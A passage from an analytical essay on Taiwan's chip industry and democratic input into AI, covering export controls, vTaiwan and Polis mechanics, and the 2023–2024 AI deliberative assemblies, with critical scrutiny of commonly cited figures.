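Chinese AI offers an even clearer counterexample. DeepSeek said that it trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors, which TSMC made. R1 failed all of Ko's questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. According to Lin, American officials also believe that a later DeepSeek model was trained on restricted Blackwell chips. A model built with Taiwanese chips thus denies that Taiwan is a country, which suggests that democratic hardware does not make AI democratic.

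### What China's shortage of chips shows

The best argument for the importance of Taiwan's hardware is that China struggles to replace it. Huawei can't use TSMC's best processes, so it relies on SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced Dutch machines for printing chips. China has plenty of energy for data centres, but Huawei makes far fewer AI processors than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Chip smuggling into China is further evidence of this, since few buyers would take that risk for something they could easily get at home.

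If TSMC had been free to make chips for Huawei with its best processes, China's largest data centres would presumably be more powerful. The restriction leaves a government that censors its people and threatens its neighbours with less computing power, which matters to anyone worried about automated surveillance or AI weapons. Conversely, if Beijing controlled Taiwan and kept the factories running, it could decide which American companies got processors.

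Export controls therefore seem to work to some extent, despite the smuggling. But a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily lead to weaker AI, because Chinese companies can rent computing abroad and use the chips they have more efficiently. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in one quarter of 2026, although 蘇 attributes much of that growth to chips for PCs and memory rather than AI processors.

The shortage also doesn't depend on Taiwan being a democracy. If TSMC's plants were in Abu Dhabi and used the same American equipment, Washington could still have cut off Huawei. The shortage depends on Washington having power over the factories and Beijing not controlling them. Taiwanese democracy probably helps to keep things that way, since few people on the island want to live under Beijing's rule and voters can act on that. So the chips may help to protect democracies, but those democracies can still leave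 every decision about their AI to a few companies.

### The public's say over the industry

People in Taiwan have had some influence over where chip plants go. TSMC gave up a planned site at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, in October 2023 after residents protested against losing their land. They had no formal right to stop the plant, but they could organise, talk to journalists and threaten to vote against politicians. Residents in China would have much less power to influence a company's plans for a plant.

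Farmers have had less success over water. During the drought of 2021, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland and compensated the owners, while chip plants mostly kept their supply. Ministers did this without asking the farmers, though they had emergency powers and a defensible economic reason.

Of the issues affecting chip production, electricity has come closest to being decided by the public. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's power, and the island's last nuclear reactor shut down in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about 4.3 million people voted to restart the plant if it was safe, almost three times as many as voted against. The proposal still failed because it needed the support of a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million. A successful vote would have bound the government, but the referendum did not cover whether so much power should go to chips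 or what the chips should be for.

The public has had the least say over moving production abroad. TSMC's chairman announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States at the White House with Trump in March 2025. Taiwan's economics ministry has to approve large investments abroad, and the legislature can question ministers about them, but there was no public consultation on whether or how quickly to move. Business leaders now recommend a "made with Taiwan" model that is less concentrated on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026). Satoshi Inomata, a Japanese trade economist, warned in Domino Theory that companies such as TSMC could thrive abroad while people in Taiwan lost jobs and their government lost bargaining power with its allies.

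TSMC already has some of that bargaining power. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that suppliers heard the company assert its strength more openly than before on its October earnings call. When advanced capacity is short, TSMC and its customers use contracts that the public can't read to settle who gets it.

### Whether chips pay for Taiwanese models

TSMC's profit would pay for a national model many times over. The company earned NT$763 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about NT$345 million an hour. At that rate, it would earn the lower estimate of TAIDE's original budget in less than an hour and the higher one in six to nine hours.

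Some of this money reaches the government, which taxes company profits at 20% and owns about 6% of TSMC through its National Development Fund. But the taxes and dividends pay for all kinds of public spending, including pensions and submarines, and no rule reserves a share for language models. The National Science and Technology Council's budget was cut in early 2025, at the start of what became a record year for TSMC. There is a more direct link in the private sector, where Wistron, which profits from assembling AI servers, has promised computing time for a Taiwanese model.

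Manufacturing AI processors didn't give Taiwan privileged access to them. TSMC made the 24,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3, and TAIDE's team had 72.

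## How vTaiwan and Polis work and what they achieved

Taiwan's government used vTaiwan to consult the public about taxis, online alcohol sales and company law, but it never asked the public what the country's chips should be for. vTaiwan is the main source of Taiwan's reputation for democratic input. From 2015 it helped to settle several disputes over digital regulation, most famously one about Uber. But the usual figures overstate its record, and most of its work was over by the end of 2017.

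### From the Sunflower protests to vTaiwan

vTaiwan grew out of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community that civic hackers started in 2012. They built better versions of government websites and put them at the same addresses with "gov" changed to "g0v". In March 2014 a Kuomintang government tried to push a trade agreement with China through the legislature, and students occupied the building for about three weeks. The protesters in this Sunflower Movement feared that the deal would give Beijing too much leverage over the economy, and they also objected to the way the government was deciding it. Volunteers held discussions in the surrounding streets while g0v members broadcast the occupation. In vTaiwan's history, at least, worry about China and the demand for a say in policy began together.

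In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a minister who coordinated technology policy across ministries, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. In return she offered to treat the results as binding, according to Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016). The volunteers had a site running within weeks.

vTaiwan's first topic was a new legal form for companies with few shareholders. Discussion opened on 1 February 2015, and three months later the government had a draft law. About 200 suggestions came in online, and about 20 people contributed face to face. Three volunteers worked full-time to moderate the forum, yet a typical topic drew only tens of people. vTaiwan then adopted Polis, and according to Barry, about 1,000 people took part per issue after that.

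### The four stages

g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) divides the process into proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. The volunteers described the work in more detail for foreign journalists in g0v's *vTaiwan 外媒採訪常見 QA*:

- **Proposal:** A ministry brings a topic. A legal institute rewrites the material in plainer language, and the volunteers put it online.
- **Opinion:** Anyone can comment for about a month. Volunteers reply to questions within 24 hours and ministries within seven days. If the ministry has no clear plan yet, the volunteers may run a Polis poll.
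- **Reflection:** Officials, experts, affected groups and active commenters meet, with live video and a full transcript. The ministry responds to their recommendations within seven days.
- **Legislation:** The ministry decides whether to go ahead, drafts a bill or regulation, and answers the suggestions in writing. The legislature then treats a bill like any other.

The ministry holds the formal power throughout. Tang defended this in a January 2020 interview on SayIt (2020), an archive of meeting transcripts. Tang said that vTaiwan is for the early period when officials know almost nothing about possible solutions, and that it leaves the final decision to elected representatives to avoid competing with them for legitimacy.

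### Join, the government's own platform

People often confuse vTaiwan with Join, a government website that opened a few months after it. On Join, people can start petitions, comment on draft regulations and see how ministries spend their budgets. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018).

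Tang became digital minister in October 2016 and set up a network of "participation officers", civil servants who handle such cases inside their ministries. They choose about two cases a month for meetings modelled on vTaiwan's, and had handled 60 by January 2020. Join also covers subjects that vTaiwan doesn't, such as whether to build a hospital in the far south and whether to ban fishing in a marine park.

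It also reaches far more people. Tang said in 2020 that it had more than 10 million visitors, in a country of 23 million. A visitor may only have read a page, and someone with a phone and a laptop may count twice, so the figure doesn't support the claim in some accounts that half the population are subscribers.

The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says in *vTaiwan* that Tang's office runs vTaiwan and that officials have to take part. That description seems to fit Join and the participation officers better. In 2020, Tang described vTaiwan as closer to the volunteers than to any minister.

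### How Polis turns votes into groups

Colin Megill and friends in Seattle began developing Polis after the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. The organiser of a poll writes a question and a few "seed" statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. Tang argues that leaving out the reply button takes away most of the fun of trolling.

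The software never analyses the wording, so it worked in Chinese without any changes. It uses only the votes, in a procedure that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out in detail:

1. Polis makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0.
2. Few people vote on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven.
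3. Each person now has as many coordinates as there are statements. A standard technique, principal component analysis, reduces these to two. It finds the direction in which people's votes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of what remains. People who vote alike end up close together on the resulting map.
4. People who have cast few votes land too near the centre, because most of their row consists of averages. Polis moves them outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of them moves to twice the distance.
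5. A clustering algorithm tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups. Polis keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups.

Later versions of Polis also show statements more often if they attract agreement, get few passes or help to place people on the map. They also give new statements a large boost, which fades as votes come in.

The Polis map greatly simplifies how people voted. In the Uber poll, its two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, leaving out more than 70%. Polis also always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they broadly agree, because it has no option for a single group.

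### The consensus score

Polis ranks statements by group-informed consensus. For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as

(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2),

where the votes include disagreements and passes. It then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from looking decisive, so one agreement out of one vote counts as 2/3 instead of certainty.

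Suppose a poll has one group of 50 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in group of 50 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 40 | 5 | 45 of 70 (64%) | 41/52 × 6/22 ≈ 0.215 |
| Statement Y | 30 | 14 | 44 of 70 (63%) | 31/52 × 15/22 ≈ 0.406 |

An ordinary vote would put X narrowly ahead. Polis gives Y almost twice X's score because most people in both groups support it. A large group can't push a statement to the top by itself, which protects minorities from being outvoted. But individual votes have unequal weight, because one more agreement adds 1/22 to the small group's factor and only 1/52 to the large group's. Whether this is fair depends on whether the 20 people in the small group are a real minority with a lot at stake or just happened to sign up.

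A statement's score leaves out information, so anyone using the ranking needs to see the votes behind it. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, so indifference and opposition have the same effect. A score of 0.41 could mean that about 64% of each group agrees, or that 95% of one group and 43% of the other do. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. With two groups, a new statement that has no votes gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is higher than X's score.

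The score also doesn't measure how much people care about an issue. A poll on Join about caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse drew more than 10,000 voters. They split into those who supported caning, those who opposed it, and those who thought it too lenient. The groups agreed on preventive measures, such as alcohol locks for cars. MIT Technology Review took this to mean that people had found caning to be the wrong question. But a consensus ranking would push caning down the list simply because people disagreed about it, even if everyone still thought it the most important question.

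### The Uber poll of 2015

UberX, Uber's cheap service, used private drivers without taxi licences. The question, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客*, a copy of the original poll, was whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and car rental companies. Tang recalled in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI* that the organisers started with nine seed statements. Three were about the participants themselves, such as whether they drove for a living. Three gave the positions of ministries that disagreed with each other, and three gave those of Uber, the taxi union and rural transport co-operatives.

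Voting ran for about four weeks from mid-July. Accounts differ widely on the number of participants. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000, and g0v's page gives more than 4,000. The best figures are in Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public*, which used Polis's own data. It gives 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Only about 100 people wrote statements. Moderators removed half of the statements and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people.

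Polis divided participants into a group for Uber and a group against it. Both wanted liability insurance, safe rides and fair regulation, and nearly everyone thought Uber's arrival was a chance to improve taxis. This is useful to a ministry because it shows where a compromise might be possible. It doesn't show that the poll changed anyone's mind, since people who disliked Uber may have favoured insurance all along.

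Officials, Uber, taxi drivers and experts discussed the results at a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. By Barry's account, the government then pledged four changes:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- Higher-end taxis could take bookings by app if they didn't undercut ordinary meters.
- Apps would have to show the driver, the car, the estimated fare and customers' ratings.
- Companies would have to report each ride for tax.

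The points about ratings and tax match statements that Small and colleagues list among the most popular. The points about paint and minimum fares aren't on that list, so they probably came from the meetings and later negotiations.

The legal result was a new category of "diversified taxis", which the transport ministry introduced in 2016. Drivers of these taxis need a professional licence, but they can use cars of any colour and take bookings by app. According to g0v, Uber had accepted the consensus points. Yet it kept using unlicensed drivers, and the legislature raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and came back in April through licensed car rental companies. Further rules in 2019 ended that arrangement, and Uber moved to diversified taxis.

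The poll helped shape rules that Uber eventually had to follow, which is more than most online consultations achieve. But it didn't end the dispute, and the government never legalised the service the poll had asked about.

### The alcohol bill

The finance ministry had wanted to legalise online alcohol sales for years, but sellers could not agree on terms with groups that worried about children's access to alcohol. In March 2016 about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had a compromise. A limited number of platforms would sell alcohol, and buyers would pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. By late April the ministry had put this into a draft bill.

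The bill never became law. Tsai Ing-wen became president in May, and her government withdrew every bill still waiting for a vote. Observers told MIT Technology Review that she wanted to set her agenda apart from her predecessor's, so the bill seems to have failed for reasons unrelated to alcohol.

Barry's article, from that summer, still presents the case as a success. The process did break a deadlock, but it failed as an example of public input changing the law. The participants had done everything required of them, and a change of government cancelled the result without anyone having to answer their arguments.

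### Where the 80 percent comes from

The statistic most often quoted about vTaiwan is that about 80% of its topics led to government action. It was already in g0v's draft page from March 2018, according to which 26 cases had gone through the process by the end of February and 80% of them had "led to some decisive government action". The page doesn't define that phrase or identify which cases count. If a draft bill is enough, the alcohol case could be one of them.

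The claim grew as people repeated it. In the 2020 interview, researchers told Tang that they regularly cited "26 pieces of legislation". Tang replied that the number hadn't changed, but didn't point out that it referred to topics. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of *Plurality*, which Tang co-wrote, later reported that 80% of 28 issues had led to "legislative action". But Tang told OpenAI in 2023 that vTaiwan had passed "half a dozen laws", as well as regulations. Six laws would be about a quarter of the 26 topics, whereas 80% of them would be about 21.

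Even the figure of 26 is uncertain. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, a set of slides by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), lists 23 topics from 2015 to 2017 and one undated topic, which makes at most 24 by early 2018.

A high success rate would also be weaker evidence of vTaiwan's influence than it seems. One volunteer, Billy (雨蒼), told journalists that Jaclyn Tsai used to pick bills she wanted passed, hand them to vTaiwan and then push the results through the ministries. Many of those bills might have passed anyway, perhaps in a worse form. Measuring vTaiwan's effect would require comparing them with similar bills that skipped the process, and nobody seems to have done this. In People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, the volunteers now say they have no concrete figures on how many policies their work has directly shaped.

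The figure of 200,000 participants has a similar problem. Plurality calls them users, but People Powered describes 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. At 1,000 people per issue, 26 issues would have drawn at most 26,000 different people. Viewers of the live streams could account for some of the difference.

### No duty to answer, and decline

Jason Hsu, who helped set up vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore the results. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that it could become "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Officials also chose the topics, and Tsai Ing-wen's government limited vTaiwan to digital ones. Kao thought the government should have used the process for pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people.

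Jaclyn Tsai's original offer would have put vTaiwan near L3 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, where decisions bind the government. In practice, vTaiwan was mostly at L1, where decisions inform the government. A clause in a digital communications bill would have obliged the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums, but the bill didn't pass. Tang said it failed on a technicality, because the clause gave the duty to the cabinet as a whole and both main parties had since promised a dedicated digital agency.

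Tang's broader reply to the critics is that political pressure can make a government keep a promise even if the law doesn't. Opposition parties gain from open government, so they attack any cabinet that retreats from it. In 2016, legislators did press the new premier to keep vTaiwan going. In July he declared that all substantial national issues should go through a similar process, according to Barry. But vTaiwan took on only four topics that year.

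The list of topics by Lin and colleagues suggests that vTaiwan began to decline earlier than the usual estimate of about 2018. vTaiwan had twelve topics in 2015, four in 2016, seven in 2017, none in 2018 and one each in 2019 and 2020. By December 2019, its weekly meeting usually drew four to eight people.

The biggest fall came as Jaclyn Tsai left office, which fits the volunteers' explanation that everything depended on one determined minister. In the Chinese version of the answers for journalists, Billy says that vTaiwan no longer ran smoothly, but the English version omits that sentence.

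Plurality attributes vTaiwan's slowdown to the pandemic, the amount of volunteer work, the narrow range of topics and the lack of any duty on the government to respond. The pandemic can't explain a slowdown that started four years before it. Tang explains it more optimistically, describing vTaiwan as a laboratory whose successful parts moved to Join, the participation officers and new schemes for testing technologies under relaxed rules. This is partly convincing, since the officers' 60 cases are more than twice vTaiwan's total. But civil servants run the officers' meetings, whereas vTaiwan's volunteers had some independence from the ministries they were questioning. vTaiwan took up AI in 2023 and continues today as a small volunteer group without government support.

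### Self-selection, moderation and vague agreement

Polis participants are self-selected. For the Uber poll, the organisers invited drivers' groups and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different regions. Small and colleagues point out that participation matched or exceeded that of ordinary opinion polls, but a large number of volunteers isn't a representative sample. People at vTaiwan's recent events are mostly between 20 and 40 and well educated.

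The organisers answer that Polis is used to find arguments and points of agreement, not to estimate what share of the country holds a view. Participants in the Uber poll were told this in a note. This is a good answer as long as nobody reports that "Taiwan agreed". The consensus score can protect a minority only if some of its members take part. For the most controversial subjects, Tang recommends letting anyone help set the agenda online and leaving the decision to people chosen by lottery.

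Moats and Tseng are more worried about the organisers' influence. They note that the Uber question invited a yes or no answer, which already encourages people to split into two camps. Moderators deleted or reworded many statements, including several long complaints that the government was failing to enforce existing law against Uber. The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Statements that simply praised or attacked Uber became more common shortly after that. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps may have hardened the division, though they admit they can't prove it from the data.

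Moderators had practical reasons to cut statements. Polis couldn't yet choose which ones to show, and every duplicate wasted people's votes. Still, they removed half the statements, which is a lot of power for unelected people to have.

The consensus score also favours vague statements, a problem that Arka Dhar of OpenAI, who had tried Polis, raised with Tang in 2023. Everyone agrees that the sky is blue, but each added detail gives somebody a reason to object. One of the Uber poll's most popular statements was that the government should set up fair regulation, which gives little guidance on what the regulation should say.

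Tang accepted the point but said that bland statements are useful in the first week because they show both sides that agreement is possible. People then come back with more specific versions, so Tang said a poll should run for three or four weeks. The Uber poll partly supports this, since compulsory insurance for passengers is a specific demand, but much of the detail had to come from the meetings.

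### Open sign-up and manipulation

Anyone with the link can usually join a Polis poll, so one person might vote through many accounts. Tang told OpenAI that the method is "essentially clone proof". Tang said that if 10,000 people join and vote identically, they become a single point on the map and can't make a minority group disappear.

The map may work like that, but the published formula for the consensus score counts every vote. In the example above, suppose 1,000 fake accounts join the group of 50, agree with X and disagree with Y, and the groups otherwise stay the same. X rises only from 0.215 to 0.27, because the group of 20 still dislikes it, so Tang is right that a crowd of clones can't create a consensus from one side. But Y falls from 0.406 to 0.02, which means the clones can block any statement they vote against.

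A cleverer attacker would join the smaller group. Thirty fake accounts that agree with X but otherwise vote like the group's members would raise X to about 0.55. Thirty accounts cost little, and Beijing has an obvious interest in Taiwanese opinion. Moats and Tseng mention some signs that advanced users already know how to use the algorithm to their advantage.

Organisers can reduce the risk by running Polis inside a website that checks users' identities. That would stop most fake accounts, but it would also put off anyone who wants to criticise the government or an employer anonymously.

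## What the AI assemblies of 2023 and 2024 asked and found

In 2023 Taiwan's officials and civic hackers began asking the public about AI, partly with methods they had used on questions about taxis and alcohol. They held three exercises in less than a year. The first two used Polis and relied on people who chose to take part. For the third, organizers invited people at random by text message. Large majorities wanted to know more about when and how AI was being used. There was less agreement on whether a model should give different answers in different countries, a question closely related to what a Taiwanese model is for.

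The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) held two of the three assemblies. It became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) on 25 May 2023, the day OpenAI announced its grants for democratic input. According to moda's *Alignment Assemblies*, the goal was "for everyone to determine the development direction of AI". moda paid Taiwanese universities to run its events, so CIP seems to have contributed mainly the idea and an international network that included AI companies.

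### The ministry's poll and workshops of 2023

moda's first exercise, Democratizing AI Futures, grew out of the Ideathon, a ministry competition for creative ideas. Generative AI had made the competition's rules out of date, and one purpose of the exercise was to revise them, according to a Chinese draft of the results, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*. That gave the participants a real decision to influence, though a small one.

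The process began with a Polis poll on generative AI. By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. On average, each person voted on about 21 statements, or 17% of the total. Polis placed only 260 people in groups, presumably because the other 143 had voted on too few statements.

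Some of the results were:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should label its sources | 95% | not given | 145 |
| Intellectual property and legal liability need close study | 94% | not given | 155 |
| Civil servants need training before they use AI at work | 92% | not given | 166 |
| AI standards should consider different cultures, not just one country's views | 88% | not given | 171 |
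| Things people make are more meaningful than things AI makes | 60% | 20% | 163 |
| AI will lead to a "no-truth era" | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| The government's use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

The ministry's English version gets two of these statements wrong. It gives the disagreement about government use as 5%, and it reports people as saying that AI's creations are the more meaningful ones. The Chinese draft must be right about the first, since nobody would list a split of 36% to 5% among the most divisive results.

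Polis found three groups. One stressed human contact, one was fairly neutral and one was optimistic about AI. They had few serious conflicts, and the organisers tentatively described the majority view as positive about generative AI, with controls in some areas. That is plausible, but it gives little detail about which controls. Even the 95% who wanted sources labelled didn't have to consider whether a language model can reliably identify its sources, or who should be punished if it doesn't.

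The statement about cultures comes closest to the argument for a national model. It can support a Taiwanese model, because American developers may not consider Taiwan's views. But it also counts against letting any one country's views, including Taiwan's, determine how AI behaves.

The organisers, from National Chengchi University's Center for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability, used the poll to choose six topics for workshops in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September. The topics were the government's own use of AI, regulation, identifying false information, open data, intellectual property, and the effects on education and thinking. Staff opened the workshops with a short play. In one scene, an office worker has AI make his entry for a photo competition that closes in less than ten hours, and a judge finds that the entry borrows from other people's work. Participants then sat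 at six tables, each with experts and facilitators. They discussed AI's benefits and risks in the morning and possible laws, programmes and competition rules in the afternoon.

Participants in Taipei asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves. They also called for regular public hearings and for companies to set up internal AI review committees. Participants in Tainan wanted compulsory marks on AI-generated work, such as an identification code. The two sessions differed on the competition's categories. Most groups in Taipei saw no need to separate AI and non-AI work as long as entrants disclosed how they had used AI, while participants in Tainan recommended categories based on the proportion of AI in the work. The design did not specify which view the ministry should follow.

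Of the 95 people who attended the workshops, 61% were men and about 40% were aged 18 to 29. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, because most had entered the Ideathon. They were a sensible group to ask about competition rules, but they poorly represented the people whose jobs AI might change.

The organisers assigned volunteers to tables at random, and acknowledged that participants therefore didn't always understand their table's topic. They also doubted that citizens' consensus was enough to deal with problems that require practical experience of AI, and recommended that future events cover one topic or one profession. They said that participants would struggle to track what officials did with their proposals, and that the workshops could not guarantee any effect on policy. Yet in the same document they called the results "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation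 and primary reference for national governance", which is hard to accept given their own account of who attended.

### Recursive Public

vTaiwan's volunteers ran the second exercise with the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation in Britain and the United States. OpenAI chose their project, Recursive Public, as one of ten grant winners from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

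*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) proposed a recursive process, in which each deliberation feeds the next. It argued that AI changes too quickly for an ordinary consultation, which takes one issue to one group and produces one report. Instead, one group would set priorities, another would discuss the most disputed of them, and decision-makers would respond, with summaries going back to everyone for another round. Language models would write many of the summaries, since people could not keep up with the volume.

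The team recruited 528 people internationally, another 327 through a global youth network and 212 in Taiwan, for a total of 1,067. Devine and colleagues put participation in the online consultations at "700+", so some recruits may never have voted. Recruitment relied on personal contacts, newsletters and social media. In the international group, 52% were from the United Kingdom and about 65% were men. The team concluded that there was broad public interest in AI governance, but this group is weak evidence of that because 52% of its members already worked in or around AI.

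The international group used Polis to set the agenda. The youth and Taiwanese groups discussed what principles should guide AI on matters where human rights may conflict with local culture or law, such as women's and LGBTQ rights, and whether AI's answers should vary by place.

| Group and subject | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International: priorities for AI | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
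| Youth: human rights and local culture | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| Taiwan: human rights and local culture | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

Devine and colleagues concluded that people agree on broad questions about AI but that the agreement may break down on narrower ones. The figures are consistent with this, but the three groups were different people voting on different statements. The team also gives two totals for the youth statements, 51 and 59.

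The international group wanted transparency, environmental safeguards and a permanent forum for discussing AI regulation across borders. It opposed a world government or a global AI agency with authority over developers. Its members were more divided on geopolitics and security. Many of the points they agreed on were very general, such as that regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers (83 for, 4 against).

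The youth results included only two agreed statements, and the team described the group as split about evenly between universal principles and local adaptation. Their votes suggest that these young people accepted some local adaptation, but not when it put rights at risk. Leaving out those who passed, 79% (207 to 55) rejected the idea that ChatGPT should answer differently about women's rights depending on the country. A similar majority, 195 to 74, opposed following the laws of a country that doesn't respect human rights. But 144 people thought that ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries, and 106 disagreed.

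In Taiwan about 40 people also met in person. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide what counts as bias, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. They also disagreed about whether a model should adapt its answers to local conditions, and most preferred to let users switch between versions. TAIDE's developers had already assumed that a model for Taiwan should reflect Taiwanese language and ways of thinking more closely, but this small, self-selected group of Taiwanese people did not reach that conclusion.

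#### How well the summaries worked

The team tested Talk to the City, a program from the AI Objectives Institute. Unlike Polis, it analyses the wording of the statements. It uses a language model to extract the arguments, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts similar arguments close together on a map. It groups ideas instead of people, which helps when people share a concern but disagree about much else.

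The program gave two groups of ideas nearly identical labels, "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation", and an analyst had to work out the difference. The analyst admitted that someone else could reasonably have interpreted the map differently. The map included any statement with more than five votes if at least 75% of them were on one side, so six votes could be enough to include a statement.

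The team used Anthropic's Claude to summarise the youth discussion and reported that its summary closely matched the human one. The themes may have matched, but Claude's totals for each theme can't be the sum of the votes. Claude sorted 54 statements into three themes and gave at most 104 disagreements for any theme, yet the statement on women's rights alone had 207. A decision-maker who relied on these totals would have underestimated the opposition.

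#### What the pilot did not test

The largest gap between the design and what happened was in recursion, the plan to send disputed topics from the agenda-setting stage to a second deliberation. The question about human rights and local culture came word for word from OpenAI's list, and vTaiwan and Chatham House had already chosen it in their grant proposal. The international group's priorities therefore did not determine what the others discussed. Devine and colleagues said they would need longer before they "could truly test how outputs from one process can feed into another".

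They noted two other differences from vTaiwan's usual process. Only the Taiwanese group met face to face, and no authority had agreed to make a decision at the end. The proposal had warned that this might discourage people from taking part. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding and that the answers mattered less than improvements in the method.

Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed members of several of the funded teams. Most were happy with the experience and said that OpenAI had not interfered. But many thought OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had its own plan. Carl Miller, who worked on Recursive Public, told them that values and principles are a good way to start a discussion but poor material for writing policy. His team had chosen not to reduce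 everything to a list of agreed principles, which preserved the disagreements but made the results harder to use in training a model.

### The assembly of March 2024

moda's second exercise was much closer to a scientific survey. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, several hundred people met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning roughly that people can trust what they read and see. Deepfakes and false news were the main worry. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event for the ministry with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute.

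They used a method called deliberative polling. An ordinary poll records opinions on subjects that many people have hardly thought about. A deliberative poll is meant to show what a cross-section of the public would think with more information and time:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample and survey its members.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
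3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts.
4. After hearing the answers, they fill in the same survey again, individually and without having to reach a consensus.

The main result is the change in answers between the surveys. People can't easily fill the event with their supporters, because the organisers choose whom to invite. But the organisers also write the proposals, so participants have less control over the agenda than in Polis.

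#### From 200,000 messages to 436 people

The organisers used 111, the government's official number, to text 200,000 random mobile numbers an invitation to discuss fake messages. One recipient forwarded the invitation to Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, to find out whether it was genuine. A volunteer there judged that it probably was, because of the number and the government web address.

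The organisers received 1,760 valid responses, or 0.9% of the messages sent, and selected people to match the population by sex, age and region. They also recruited some digital workers through companies and social networks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* gives a round figure of 450 participants, while Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* gives 447. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, explains that 447 attended but 436 stayed throughout and completed both surveys. The ministry's detailed results list 233 men and 213 women, but the number of men should almost certainly be 223, which fits both the total of 436 and the published percentages.

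Audrey Tang later said that "thousands volunteered" and that the 447 participants were statistically representative by gender, occupation and place of residence. Fewer than two thousand people gave valid responses, and the claim about occupation is wrong. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers wanted about 54% of participants to need a computer or the internet for work, in line with the workforce, but the actual share was 92.7%. About 88% had a college degree or higher, and nobody came from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The organisers weighted the results by sex, age and region, which can't correct for education.

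Participants met in 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups for digital workers. Stanford's software ran the discussions by timing speakers, keeping a queue and prompting quiet members to speak. Tang has said that people had to convince the other nine at their table before an idea went further. At most, this describes how groups chose their two questions for the experts, since the published percentages come from each person's survey answers.

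#### How opinions changed

Participants rated most proposals from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted 6 or more as support. moda published the support afterwards and the change, from which one can work out the starting point:

| Proposal | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the AI algorithms they use on content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Platforms should show users lessons on spotting AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
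| Platforms should make it easy to report content and to appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break integrity standards until they pass review | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
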